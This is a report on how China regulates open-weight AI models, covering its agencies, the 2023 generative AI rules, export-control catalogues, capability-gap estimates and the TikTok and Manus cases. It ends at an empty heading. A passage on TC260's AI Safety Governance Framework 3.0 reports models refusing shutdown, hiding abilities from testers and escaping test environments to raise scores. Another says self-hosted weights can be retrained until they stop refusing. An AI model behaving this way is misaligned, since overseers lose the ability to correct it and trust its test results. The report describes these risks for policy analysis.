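# Chinese controls on frontier AI models and whether Beijing could restrict future releases

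## Open-weight models and the Chinese agencies that can restrict them

China's leading AI companies publish some of the world's most capable models as files that anyone may download, run and alter. The Chinese government permits this, although it closely controls AI services inside the country and approves them before they open to the public. In October 2026 two ministries proposed adding the most advanced models to China's list of export-controlled technologies, and since then companies have had to register some transfers abroad in advance. Beijing could go further and stop companies from publishing future models. Whether it does will depend partly on what a company gives away when it publishes a model and on which officials have power over publication.

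### What a company publishes

A language model is a program that writes text or computer code by calculating, piece by piece, what should come next. The calculation uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to make the model.

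*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, gives figures for two large models released in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has 1 trillion parameters and took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, has an estimated 1.7 to 3 trillion parameters and took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than thirty times as much computing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, marks both compute figures as speculative. The draft export rules of October 2026 nonetheless use parameters and compute to identify some of the models they would cover. "Frontier model" is a looser term, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time.

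The leading American companies mostly keep their models' weights on their own servers. People use these closed models through the company's app or website, or connect their own software through an API, and the company can refuse a request or cut off a customer. Users can download an open-weight model, run it on any sufficiently powerful machine, adapt it to new purposes and keep their data to themselves (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Developers rarely also publish the training data and code, so many specialists refuse to call these models "open source". When Chinese officials use that term, they often mean open weights.

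The licences on published models have become less restrictive. Alibaba licensed two versions of its 2024 model Qwen 2.5 for research only, though such terms don't stop people who are willing to ignore them. By 2025, both Alibaba and DeepSeek were using standard licences that let anyone use, modify and redistribute their main models.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company can shut off an API, but it can't recall a model file that thousands of people have copied. Anyone with a copy has the complete model and can alter it and upload the result under another name. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that once this happens, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where the model went. By March 2026 Luong had counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the American platform where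 most developers post their weights, and all of them would remain if the originals were deleted.

The developer also can't rely on its safety measures staying in place once others have the weights. A company that runs its own service can screen what users ask and what the model answers, but someone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave out the screening and retrain the model until it stops refusing. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist trick questions.

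Hardware limits who can use a downloaded model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of machines to run at full capacity. A senior engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publication therefore changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with these models, and the United States, which has it, already owns better ones. The argument is sound in the short term but weakens over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. A government that wants to keep others from using a model's abilities therefore has to act before the model is published.

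### The companies

Seven developers matter most here.

- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup whose R1 model shook global markets in January 2025. It publishes its weights.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. It publishes most of them but has sold some of the strongest only through its API.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, among them Kimi K3 of July 2026.
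- Z.ai, until recently called Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Its flagship was closed in 2024; it turned to publishing weights after DeepSeek's success with R1.
- MiniMax, a startup with a Hong Kong stock listing, publishes models built for coding and for long tasks with many steps.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed, though Meinhardt and colleagues count it among the companies that also work on open ones.
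- Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, is another large firm on their list of open-model developers.

Commercial incentives explain much of this pattern. A startup short of chips cannot serve millions of customers itself, and releasing free weights brings it attention, investors and recruits. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it has more reason to make customers use its models through its own servers. Chinese press reports cited by Cheung and Wang describe a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which engineers argued for full publication and managers argued for API revenue. Alibaba then kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, but later published the top Qwen 3.8 model. Webster thinks commercial strategy is the most likely reason Alibaba kept that version of Qwen 3.6 closed. A government order is therefore only one possible reason for a Chinese company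 to withhold a model.

### The agencies

Four bodies hold most of the relevant powers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and AI services for the public, and it runs the approval system that grew out of the 2023 generative AI rules. It also helps define "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or social stability. The draft export rules would cover some models based on whether developers trained them on such data.

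The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) runs export controls, and its main instrument for technology is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which it has kept since 2001. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the catalogue's revision by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, companies can export technology freely by default and need only register the contract, but they need a licence for technology in the restricted class and cannot export technology in the prohibited class. The Ministry of Science and Technology shares responsibility for the catalogue and issued the October draft jointly with the Commerce Ministry, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports.

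The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, leads security reviews of foreign investment, including foreign attempts to acquire Chinese AI companies along with their staff and technology. The NDRC also has a promotional role. In July 2026 it published an action plan for helping developing countries with AI, and Cheung and Wang regard access to Chinese models as the main thing that effort offers.

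### Four things that "restricting a model" can mean

The agencies' powers apply at different stages of a model's life cycle, and a report that China may "restrict" its models can refer to any of four actions.

The Cyberspace Administration decides whether a chatbot or similar service can launch to the public in China. Refusing a launch does not by itself stop anyone from getting the model's weights, because the approval covers a service in China, not a file on a foreign platform.

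An agency can also delay a release while experts examine the model. Delay is the mildest of the four if the model comes out unchanged, and the hardest for outsiders to detect. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of its own schedule. The public record might have looked much the same if officials had asked for those eleven days.

The Commerce Ministry is the agency that can require a licence for transferring a model abroad. According to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, the interim registration that began on 16 October applies when a company sells ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry later names. The licence requirement is still a proposal. The Straits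 Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, installing a covered model on servers overseas would count as an export, while open-source releases would get simplified treatment such as automatic licences. Such a rule could leave open publication almost unaffected, but it could also severely restrict it if the ministry stopped granting licences, because a company that posts a model for anyone to download cannot limit it to users in China.

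The most drastic restriction would be to forbid a company from publishing a model's weights, though the company could still sell access through an app or API. Some Chinese scholars want this power written into law. Huang Li has called for a list of models that companies may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security holes in computer systems. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed three tiers: a simple filing for basic models, export controls and a security assessment for frontier models, and in principle no publication for technology that bears on national security. Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that this tiered approach had support among scholars and in official media but had not made it into legislation. Webster doubts that the lack of a statute would prevent Beijing from blocking a release. He writes that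 the government can do so "through legal or other means", and he infers from the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in them.

### Equal weight for development and security

Chinese leaders consistently pair development with security when they describe the choice. Xi Jinping said in 2014 that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". The 2023 generative AI rules make this a regulatory principle, committing the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Xi did the same at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He called for open source and openness under the first of four headings, and for awareness of risk and AI that stays secure and controllable under the second. He closed by asking for better measures against loss of control.

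Webster disagrees with some observers who took the line about open source as a decision in favour of open weights. The phrase dates from a 2017 government plan, before today's language models existed, and the speech also presented control as an aim alongside openness. He thinks Beijing has embraced open models without deciding how to balance the two aims.

The terms in the formula are also less opposed than they sound in English. Mandarin generally uses one word for both "security" and "safety", and the official idea of security includes sovereignty and economic strength. A Chinese bank or ministry that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad and can lose access overnight. If it has a model's weights, it can run the model offline, even on classified files. Cheung and Wang see this as the reason open weights fit Beijing's security aims. Officials can therefore defend either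 publication or a ban in the name of security, and no one can predict from the formula alone which they will choose. Webster's working guess is that they will intervene only when risks they cannot reduce by other means outweigh the economic and reputational gains.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

That judgment depends partly on how far China trails the United States in AI. Chinese experts have told Webster that if AI systems prove dangerous in some unexpected way, the Americans will probably find out first, which would give Beijing time to block a Chinese release. How much time depends on the gap, which Webster says people in Silicon Valley commonly put at roughly six months.

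The newest measurement of how far open models trail closed ones is in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Raschka takes an open model's score on a combined index of tests, finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score, and counts the days since. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Between releases the figure grows by one every day, so estimates differ partly because they were made on different dates.

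The choice of tests matters more. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind American models. On the tests that DeepSeek itself had reported, it looked level with American models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare for them. It modeled the chance that a model solves a task as σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. On the resulting scale, every 200 points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about twelve times as good. The gap varied by subject. DeepSeek's model answered 90% of a set of hard science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5, but solved an estimated 32% of difficult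 hacking challenges, against 71%.

Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, finds the same split across 17 sets of tests, with open models trailing by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models from 2023 to the end of 2025 is seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. In October 2026 it put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber skills, the field where a leaked or published model could do Beijing the most immediate harm. All these figures compare publicly available models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the gap, because American companies often hold back their strongest models while Chinese ones tend to release quickly.

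Some reports give much smaller gaps, expressed as percentages. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a figure of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. These percentages mean little unless the scale is known. On the index Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a shortfall of 8%. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the two models score 47 and 65 on a different index from the same testing firm, a shortfall of 28%.

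The longest estimate comes from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who told investors in May 2026 that China was two years behind in computing power, with 5% of the American total. The ChinaTalk analysis uses a similar ratio, a sixteenfold American advantage, and cites an estimate that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is roughly half that. According to the same estimate, most of the difference is due to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies have been tightening their defences against distillation, and Washington has moved to cut off Chinese developers' access to rented chips elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that these two efforts together could widen the gap to nine months.

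## The 2023 generative AI rules: approval before a public launch in China

A company must get approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before opening a chatbot to the Chinese public, even if the model is far from the frontier. This requirement comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. Officials wrote the rules mainly to control what chatbots tell people. The rules do much less to limit what a model could help someone do, and they barely restrict the publication of model weights.

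### Who needs approval

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Selling access through an API counts as offering a service, so the rules still apply to a company that leaves the app to somebody else. The Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A bank can therefore run a model for its own staff, and a laboratory can train one of any size, without filing it with the CAC. The Measures also don't cover a Chinese company's service for customers abroad. If a foreign service doesn't comply, the CAC can call on other agencies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

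Article 17 requires the security assessment and the filing only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define the phrase, but a general chatbot that can discuss politics with millions of people clearly fits it.

The rules also place other duties on every provider. Providers must use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, and they need consent or another legal ground to use personal information. They must respect intellectual property, work to make the training data accurate and varied, and prevent discrimination. Their services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads harmful falsehoods.

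The rules treat the provider as the producer of whatever its model writes. A company that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report it to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the company must restrict them or cut them off, keep records and report the violation. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and other laws allow heavier ones.

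### From training data to a filing number

TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, set the pass marks that the Measures lack, first in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, this document set the criteria for the Article 17 assessment. Its successor is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, which are subject to the standard, helped draft it alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

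The Standardization Administration of China classifies the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. But the standard's stated purpose is to support filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that ignored it would have to convince the CAC another way.

Suppose a startup wants to train a text model and offer it as a public chatbot. Before it collects data from a website or an existing dataset, it takes a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", it has to exclude the source. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. The label covers 29 kinds of content, including discrimination, incitement to subversion, and breaches of copyright and privacy. If the startup uses foreign data, it has to combine them with Chinese data in a "reasonable" proportion, but the standard gives no figure. It then filters the remaining data with keywords, software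 classifiers and human spot checks.

During training, the startup has to treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. Workers write or label examples of safe answers, and a reviewer must approve each one. The startup also has to check the model regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour.

Next the startup builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. These are the 29 already mentioned, plus inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Each of the 17 risks involving political content or discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. The startup also prepares one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The only figures for the share of each set that the model must get right come from a guide by Tech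 Jacks Solutions. The rest of the table follows the standard itself.

| What the tester checks | Material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, checked by hand | At least 4,000 items of each data type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | At least 10% of each data type | At least 98% acceptable |
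| The model's answers | Sample of its output, tested for 31 risks | At least 90% free of all 31 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last test prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses all sensitive questions. The test must cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and revolutionary martyrs, as well as gender and health, and the model must be able to discuss each subject acceptably.

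The 90% mark applies to the model's own output, before any filter in the finished product changes it. A company therefore can't rely on a filter alone and has to train the model itself to be cautious. If it later publishes the same weights, they will still reflect that training.

The company can run the tests itself, and regulators and outside testing bodies can use the same methods to check its work. The company then goes through its local CAC office. A company that offers its own model has to complete a filing with the national CAC, while an app that calls a model already on file needs only a registration with the local office. For a public chatbot, the filing works as an approval, although the Chinese word for it, *bei'an*, suggests a simple notification.

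Once the service launches, the company has to display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Under the standard, it also keeps a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly, and employs people to monitor the service. It watches what users type and suspends those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. After an important update to the model, it has to repeat its own safety assessment.

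By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services and registrations for 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They completed 133 of the filings in September and October, including three for models that run on a phone. At the end of 2025 there had been 748 filings, 446 of them from that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The first ten months of 2026 added 497, more than all of 2025. The process may delay individual companies, but it hasn't kept large numbers of services off the market.

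It is harder to judge how strictly officials apply the standard. The Georgetown University centre that published the English translation doubts that they can enforce its more demanding parts while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and replacing their models so quickly. Officials do act against finished products. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first stage of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

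### Other rules, and which of them bind

Several other instruments apply to the same companies. All but the last are binding.

- The algorithm registry is older than the Measures. Rules in force since March 2022 make online services that recommend or rank content, and that can influence public opinion, file their algorithms and assess their security. In January 2023 China extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, speech, images or video. As the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) explains, this second set of rules also binds companies that supply the technology to a service. Article 17 of the Measures sends chatbot providers to the same registry, so they file an algorithm as well as a service.
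- Since 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video in two ways, with a mark that users can see and an identifier embedded in the file's metadata, as Singh (2025), in *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection*, describes.
- The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026 and brought AI into one of China's basic security statutes. The draft combined support for AI research and computing infrastructure with stronger ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety oversight. It also raised the top fine for companies to as much as 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, according to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter| Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties* (2025). Separate rules have required network operators since November 2025 to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one to four hours.
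- The AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance. TC260 writes it under the CAC's direction and has issued a new edition every September since 2024. Version 2.0 appeared in 2025, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports the release of version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. No company can be fined for departing from it, but it's the best public record of what the regulator worries about.

### Hacking, biological weapons and loss of control

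The national standard's list of 31 risks doesn't mention hacking, biological weapons or AI that escapes human control. A request for help with a computer or biological virus could still fall under the headings for national security or for content that other laws prohibit, and a careful tester could include such questions in the bank. But the 90% pass mark isn't designed for them, because an error rate that may be tolerable for offensive remarks is too high for working instructions to make a pathogen. If a tester samples evenly from a bank of 2,000 questions, 50 of which concern national security, those questions make up 2.5% of the sample. A model could give a dangerous answer to every one and still score 97.5% overall. The separate refusal test might catch some of these failures, but it also allows a few.

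The method also tests a model's answers rather than its abilities. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for an attack program without removing its skill at finding security holes, and those refusals give little protection once the weights are public. A regulator concerned about attacks with a published model would need to test its abilities with the refusals removed before the company published it, but the Measures don't require this.

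Officials have written about these dangers at length elsewhere. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that Version 2.0 of the Framework showed growing concern about both the abuse of open-source models and the loss of control over AI. The Framework's drafters wrote in the first edition, in 2024, that they couldn't rule out future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published by Prothom Alo. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" one of their principles.

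TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes incidents in which models refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework warns that AI lets people with little skill carry out complex cyberattacks, and that AI agents, which plan and act by themselves, may start an attack to complete a legitimate task. It acknowledges that the safeguards of open-source models may be lost once the models are published, but it also faults closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safety mechanisms.

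The same document makes innovation the "first priority" and recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under supervision without being punished for every mistake. It also covers a much wider range of risks than most American proposals. A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, notes that its list includes ideological security, the loss of cultural diversity and other countries' export controls. The commentary also describes a new five-level scale for grading risks, which is currently non-binding but could one day help regulators decide which models need closer inspection.

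Guidance on AI agents is the closest to becoming law. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued guidelines that stress safety and control but also promote 19 uses for agents, from scientific research to public services, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines treat loss of control during operation as a security risk and call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first in the world, according to a version of the report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. A mandatory standard would give regulators a legal minimum for what an AI system does as well as for what it writes,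 which the current rules lack. Its effect on published weights depends on whether the drafters apply it to the model or only to the finished agent.

### Posting weights on a foreign site

The Measures don't mention publishing weights, and their wording suggests that a company that only posts weights abroad is outside their scope. They define generative AI technology as models and related techniques, and a provider as someone who uses that technology to provide a service. Weights posted on Hugging Face don't generate anything until someone runs them. The exemption for developers that don't serve the Chinese public also fits a company that trains a model, uploads it and offers no chatbot or API in China. If another company uses the weights to build a public chatbot in China, that company becomes the provider and has to meet the Measures' requirements.

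The definition of a provider includes those who offer services "through programmable interfaces and other means", so a regulator could argue for the opposite reading by claiming that a file Chinese users can download is one of the other means. This stretches the text, because the phrase describes ways of providing a service.

The national standard is another reason to doubt the broad reading. When a provider installs a model on a customer's device, the standard requires activation through an official channel, a module that screens the output and keeps logs, and regular updates to the list of keywords. A company that posts weights for anyone to copy can't guarantee any of this. If the CAC regarded such a post as a public service, the usual way of publishing an open-weight model would not meet the standard, yet Chinese companies have published leading models that way for years.

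The CAC still has influence over most of these releases, because few important developers only post weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all run chatbots for the Chinese public. They need filings for these chatbots, and inspectors can question them about the data and algorithms behind the services. An official who disliked a planned release abroad could informally press a company that has a Chinese product to protect, even if the Measures did not cover the release. Such pressure would leave little trace, and it would work less well on a small laboratory with no Chinese service.

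The draft export controls of October 2026 address transfers abroad more directly, but they exclude technology that companies have already open-sourced, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*.

### Faster standards and a possible AI law

At a press conference on new sources of growth on 3 November 2026, the NDRC promised to speed up a comprehensive AI law and to set safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警*. Unlike the current filing system, such standards could apply during training or to a finished model with no service attached, so they could cover a company that only publishes weights.

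According to the Vietnamese outlet Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that developers and operators must manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The government would ease the burden with transition periods and industry-specific sandboxes, and would regularly revise outdated rules. It would also keep encouraging open AI development under the five-year plan that runs to 2030. Bloomberg, cited in the Korean broadcaster SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, interprets this as Beijing looking for a balance as it recognises that AI could escape control or be used in cyberattacks.

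The commitment to open development makes an early general ban on publishing weights less likely. Nothing Wang said rules out a safety test for the few most capable models, but in these accounts the NDRC gave no date for the new standards and named no test that a model would have to pass.

The promise of an AI law isn't new either. Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, and the NDRC called for faster progress again in July. In August a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its "research" into broader AI legislation, which suggests an early stage. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that China still had no comprehensive AI law in December. China also hasn't adopted compulsory testing of frontier models before publication, although officials discussed stricter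 pre-release review in July. The closest measure in preparation is the standard for agents.

Some experts who advise the government want any new restrictions to be narrow. At a Hong Kong forum reported in December, Gong Ke, head of a national institute for AI strategy, called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents and argued that evidence and the market should set the pace of development. Gao Wen, a member of the national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that restrictions should target systems that can exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such restrictions might not cover a published model that is very good at hacking but does exactly what its user tells it.

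## TikTok and Manus: how Beijing has blocked transfers of AI technology before

The generative AI rules barely apply to a model that a company posts abroad, but China has other powers over technology that leaves the country. It has used them in two prominent AI deals. In 2020 Beijing required a Chinese export licence for the sale of TikTok's American business. In 2026 it ordered Meta to give up Manus, a startup Meta had already bought.

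### The export catalogue and its three classes

The Foreign Trade Law of 1994 lets the government restrict or prohibit technology exports on grounds including national security, public morals and the development of a domestic industry, so officials don't have to show that a technology is dangerous before they control it. A revision in force since March 2026 broadens these powers. Geopolitechs' *Strengthening Legal Toolkit for International Economic Confrontation* translates the main changes, including a new final clause that covers "any other circumstances" requiring a restriction. In wartime the government could already take any measure it considered necessary, and the revision extends this power to "other emergency situations in international relations".

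The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the procedure in its Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, which took effect in 2002. The regulations define an export as any transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. This includes selling or licensing a patent, handing over a trade secret and providing technical services.

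The regulations also establish the three classes of technology: prohibited, restricted and free. A contract to export free technology is valid even if the company fails to register it. To export restricted technology, a company must first apply for a licence. Officials have 30 working days to decide whether to approve the application in principle, and the company may not hold substantive talks with a foreign buyer or sign a contract until they approve it. The company then submits the signed contract for a second review of up to 15 working days, and the contract takes effect when the ministry issues the licence. Under Commerce Ministry measures from 2009, companies apply to their province's commerce office, which reviews the trade side while the provincial science office reviews the technology.

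A company that exports prohibited technology, or restricted technology without a licence, can face prosecution for smuggling, illegal business or leaking state secrets. In lesser cases the ministry can fine it and cancel its right to trade abroad. The revised law sets the fine at one to five times the illegal gains if these exceed 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. For smaller gains or none, the maximum fine is 500,000 yuan. A company that gave away restricted technology would therefore risk only a small fine, and the threat of prosecution or a trading ban would be a much stronger deterrent.

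The ministries update the catalogue irregularly. They changed it in 2008 and not again until 2020, and a new edition in December 2023 replaced the 2020 changes. Most of the recent additions, with the early exception of the software behind TikTok, have been methods for processing rare earths and making magnets and battery materials. ChinaTalk notes that China's dominance in these fields gives it leverage over other countries.

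### TikTok, 2020 to 2026

In August 2020 President Donald Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business within 90 days. ByteDance was already talking to two groups of buyers, one led by Oracle and the other made up of Microsoft and Walmart. On 28 August, two weeks after the order, the Commerce Ministry added 23 technologies to the catalogue and changed the entries for 21 others, according to Caixin Global's *China Fights Back With Potential Spoiler for U.S. TikTok Takeover* (2020).

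*Revisions to the Content of the Catalog* (2020), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis" among the new entries. This describes how TikTok chooses the next video, though the entries didn't name TikTok. Another new entry covered voice recognition and similar ways of interacting with AI. Both were in the restricted class, so ByteDance could still sell if it got a licence.

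The next day Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the state news agency Xinhua that TikTok's buyer would need ByteDance's core algorithms to keep the app running. ByteDance would have to sell or license them across the border, he said, which made the deal an export. Cui advised the company to consider suspending its talks. ByteDance had argued that TikTok was based outside China and not subject to Chinese law, but the catalogue applied to the technology and its owner in China.

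The timing put pressure on the buyers as well. The two official checks can take 45 working days, or nine weeks, and Trump's deadline was then eleven weeks away. The ministry said it had been consulting on the changes since July 2018, before Trump's order, and the long list of unrelated technologies in farming, medicine and machine tools supports that. The earlier consultation doesn't explain why the ministry published the list in the middle of the negotiations. CSET's translator thought Beijing had spoken through a professor so that it could still let the sale go ahead.

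The sale didn't happen, although the Chinese rule was only one of the obstacles. American courts blocked Trump's threatened ban on the app, and President Joe Biden withdrew it in 2021. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app or have it blocked. The American and Chinese governments agreed on the outline of a deal in September 2025, and TikTok and ByteDance closed it on 22 January 2026.

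Under that deal, a new joint venture handles data security and content moderation for American users. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi together own 45% of it, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance keeps 19.9%, making it the largest single shareholder. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, describes a memo in which TikTok's chief executive says ByteDance also keeps the algorithm's intellectual property and licenses it to the venture for a fee. The venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data.

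China had long maintained that the algorithm must by law stay under Chinese control. The licence comes close to that position, since Beijing let Americans use the technology without owning it. It fits the American law less well, because that law forbids "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" between ByteDance and the new owners (Fortune, 2026). Beijing was not solely responsible for the result. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, finds that the deal looks a lot like a plan ByteDance itself had proposed years earlier. But the 2020 listing meant that no American government could arrange a full sale of the algorithm without Chinese consent.

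### Manus, 2025 to 2026

Manus is an AI agent that can browse the web, write reports and carry out other tasks with little supervision. A Chinese startup called Butterfly Effect, founded in 2022, launched it in March 2025. After an investment round led by the American firm Benchmark, the company moved its headquarters and main engineers to Singapore that summer. It laid off most of its staff in China and stopped offering services there. By the end of the year, subscriptions were earning it money at a rate of $100 million a year.

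Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, for about $2 billion according to Reuters, and soon began building the technology into its own products. On 8 January the Commerce Ministry announced an assessment of the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* (2026). The NDRC and the antitrust regulator also examined it. In March the authorities summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country.

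In a one-sentence decision on 27 April, the NDRC prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. According to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, someone briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that undoing a completed purchase was hard in practice. This person thought the order was mostly a warning to others and a way to gain leverage before a meeting between Xi and Trump.

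The companies undid the acquisition. Meta stopped sharing data with Manus and began separating the two businesses. In August Manus told some users to back up their work because it would delete data they had created since Meta bought the company. On 1 September it announced that it was independent again and that its founders would continue to run it, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026).

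RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, a Portuguese summary of Financial Times reporting, gives the terms of the buyback as of August. Earlier investors and the management would buy Manus back for the roughly $2 billion Meta had paid. Benchmark would not take part, and Tencent would buy most of Benchmark's stake and become the largest shareholder, though without a majority. Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel ban once Meta's purchase was undone.

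### The power that Beijing used

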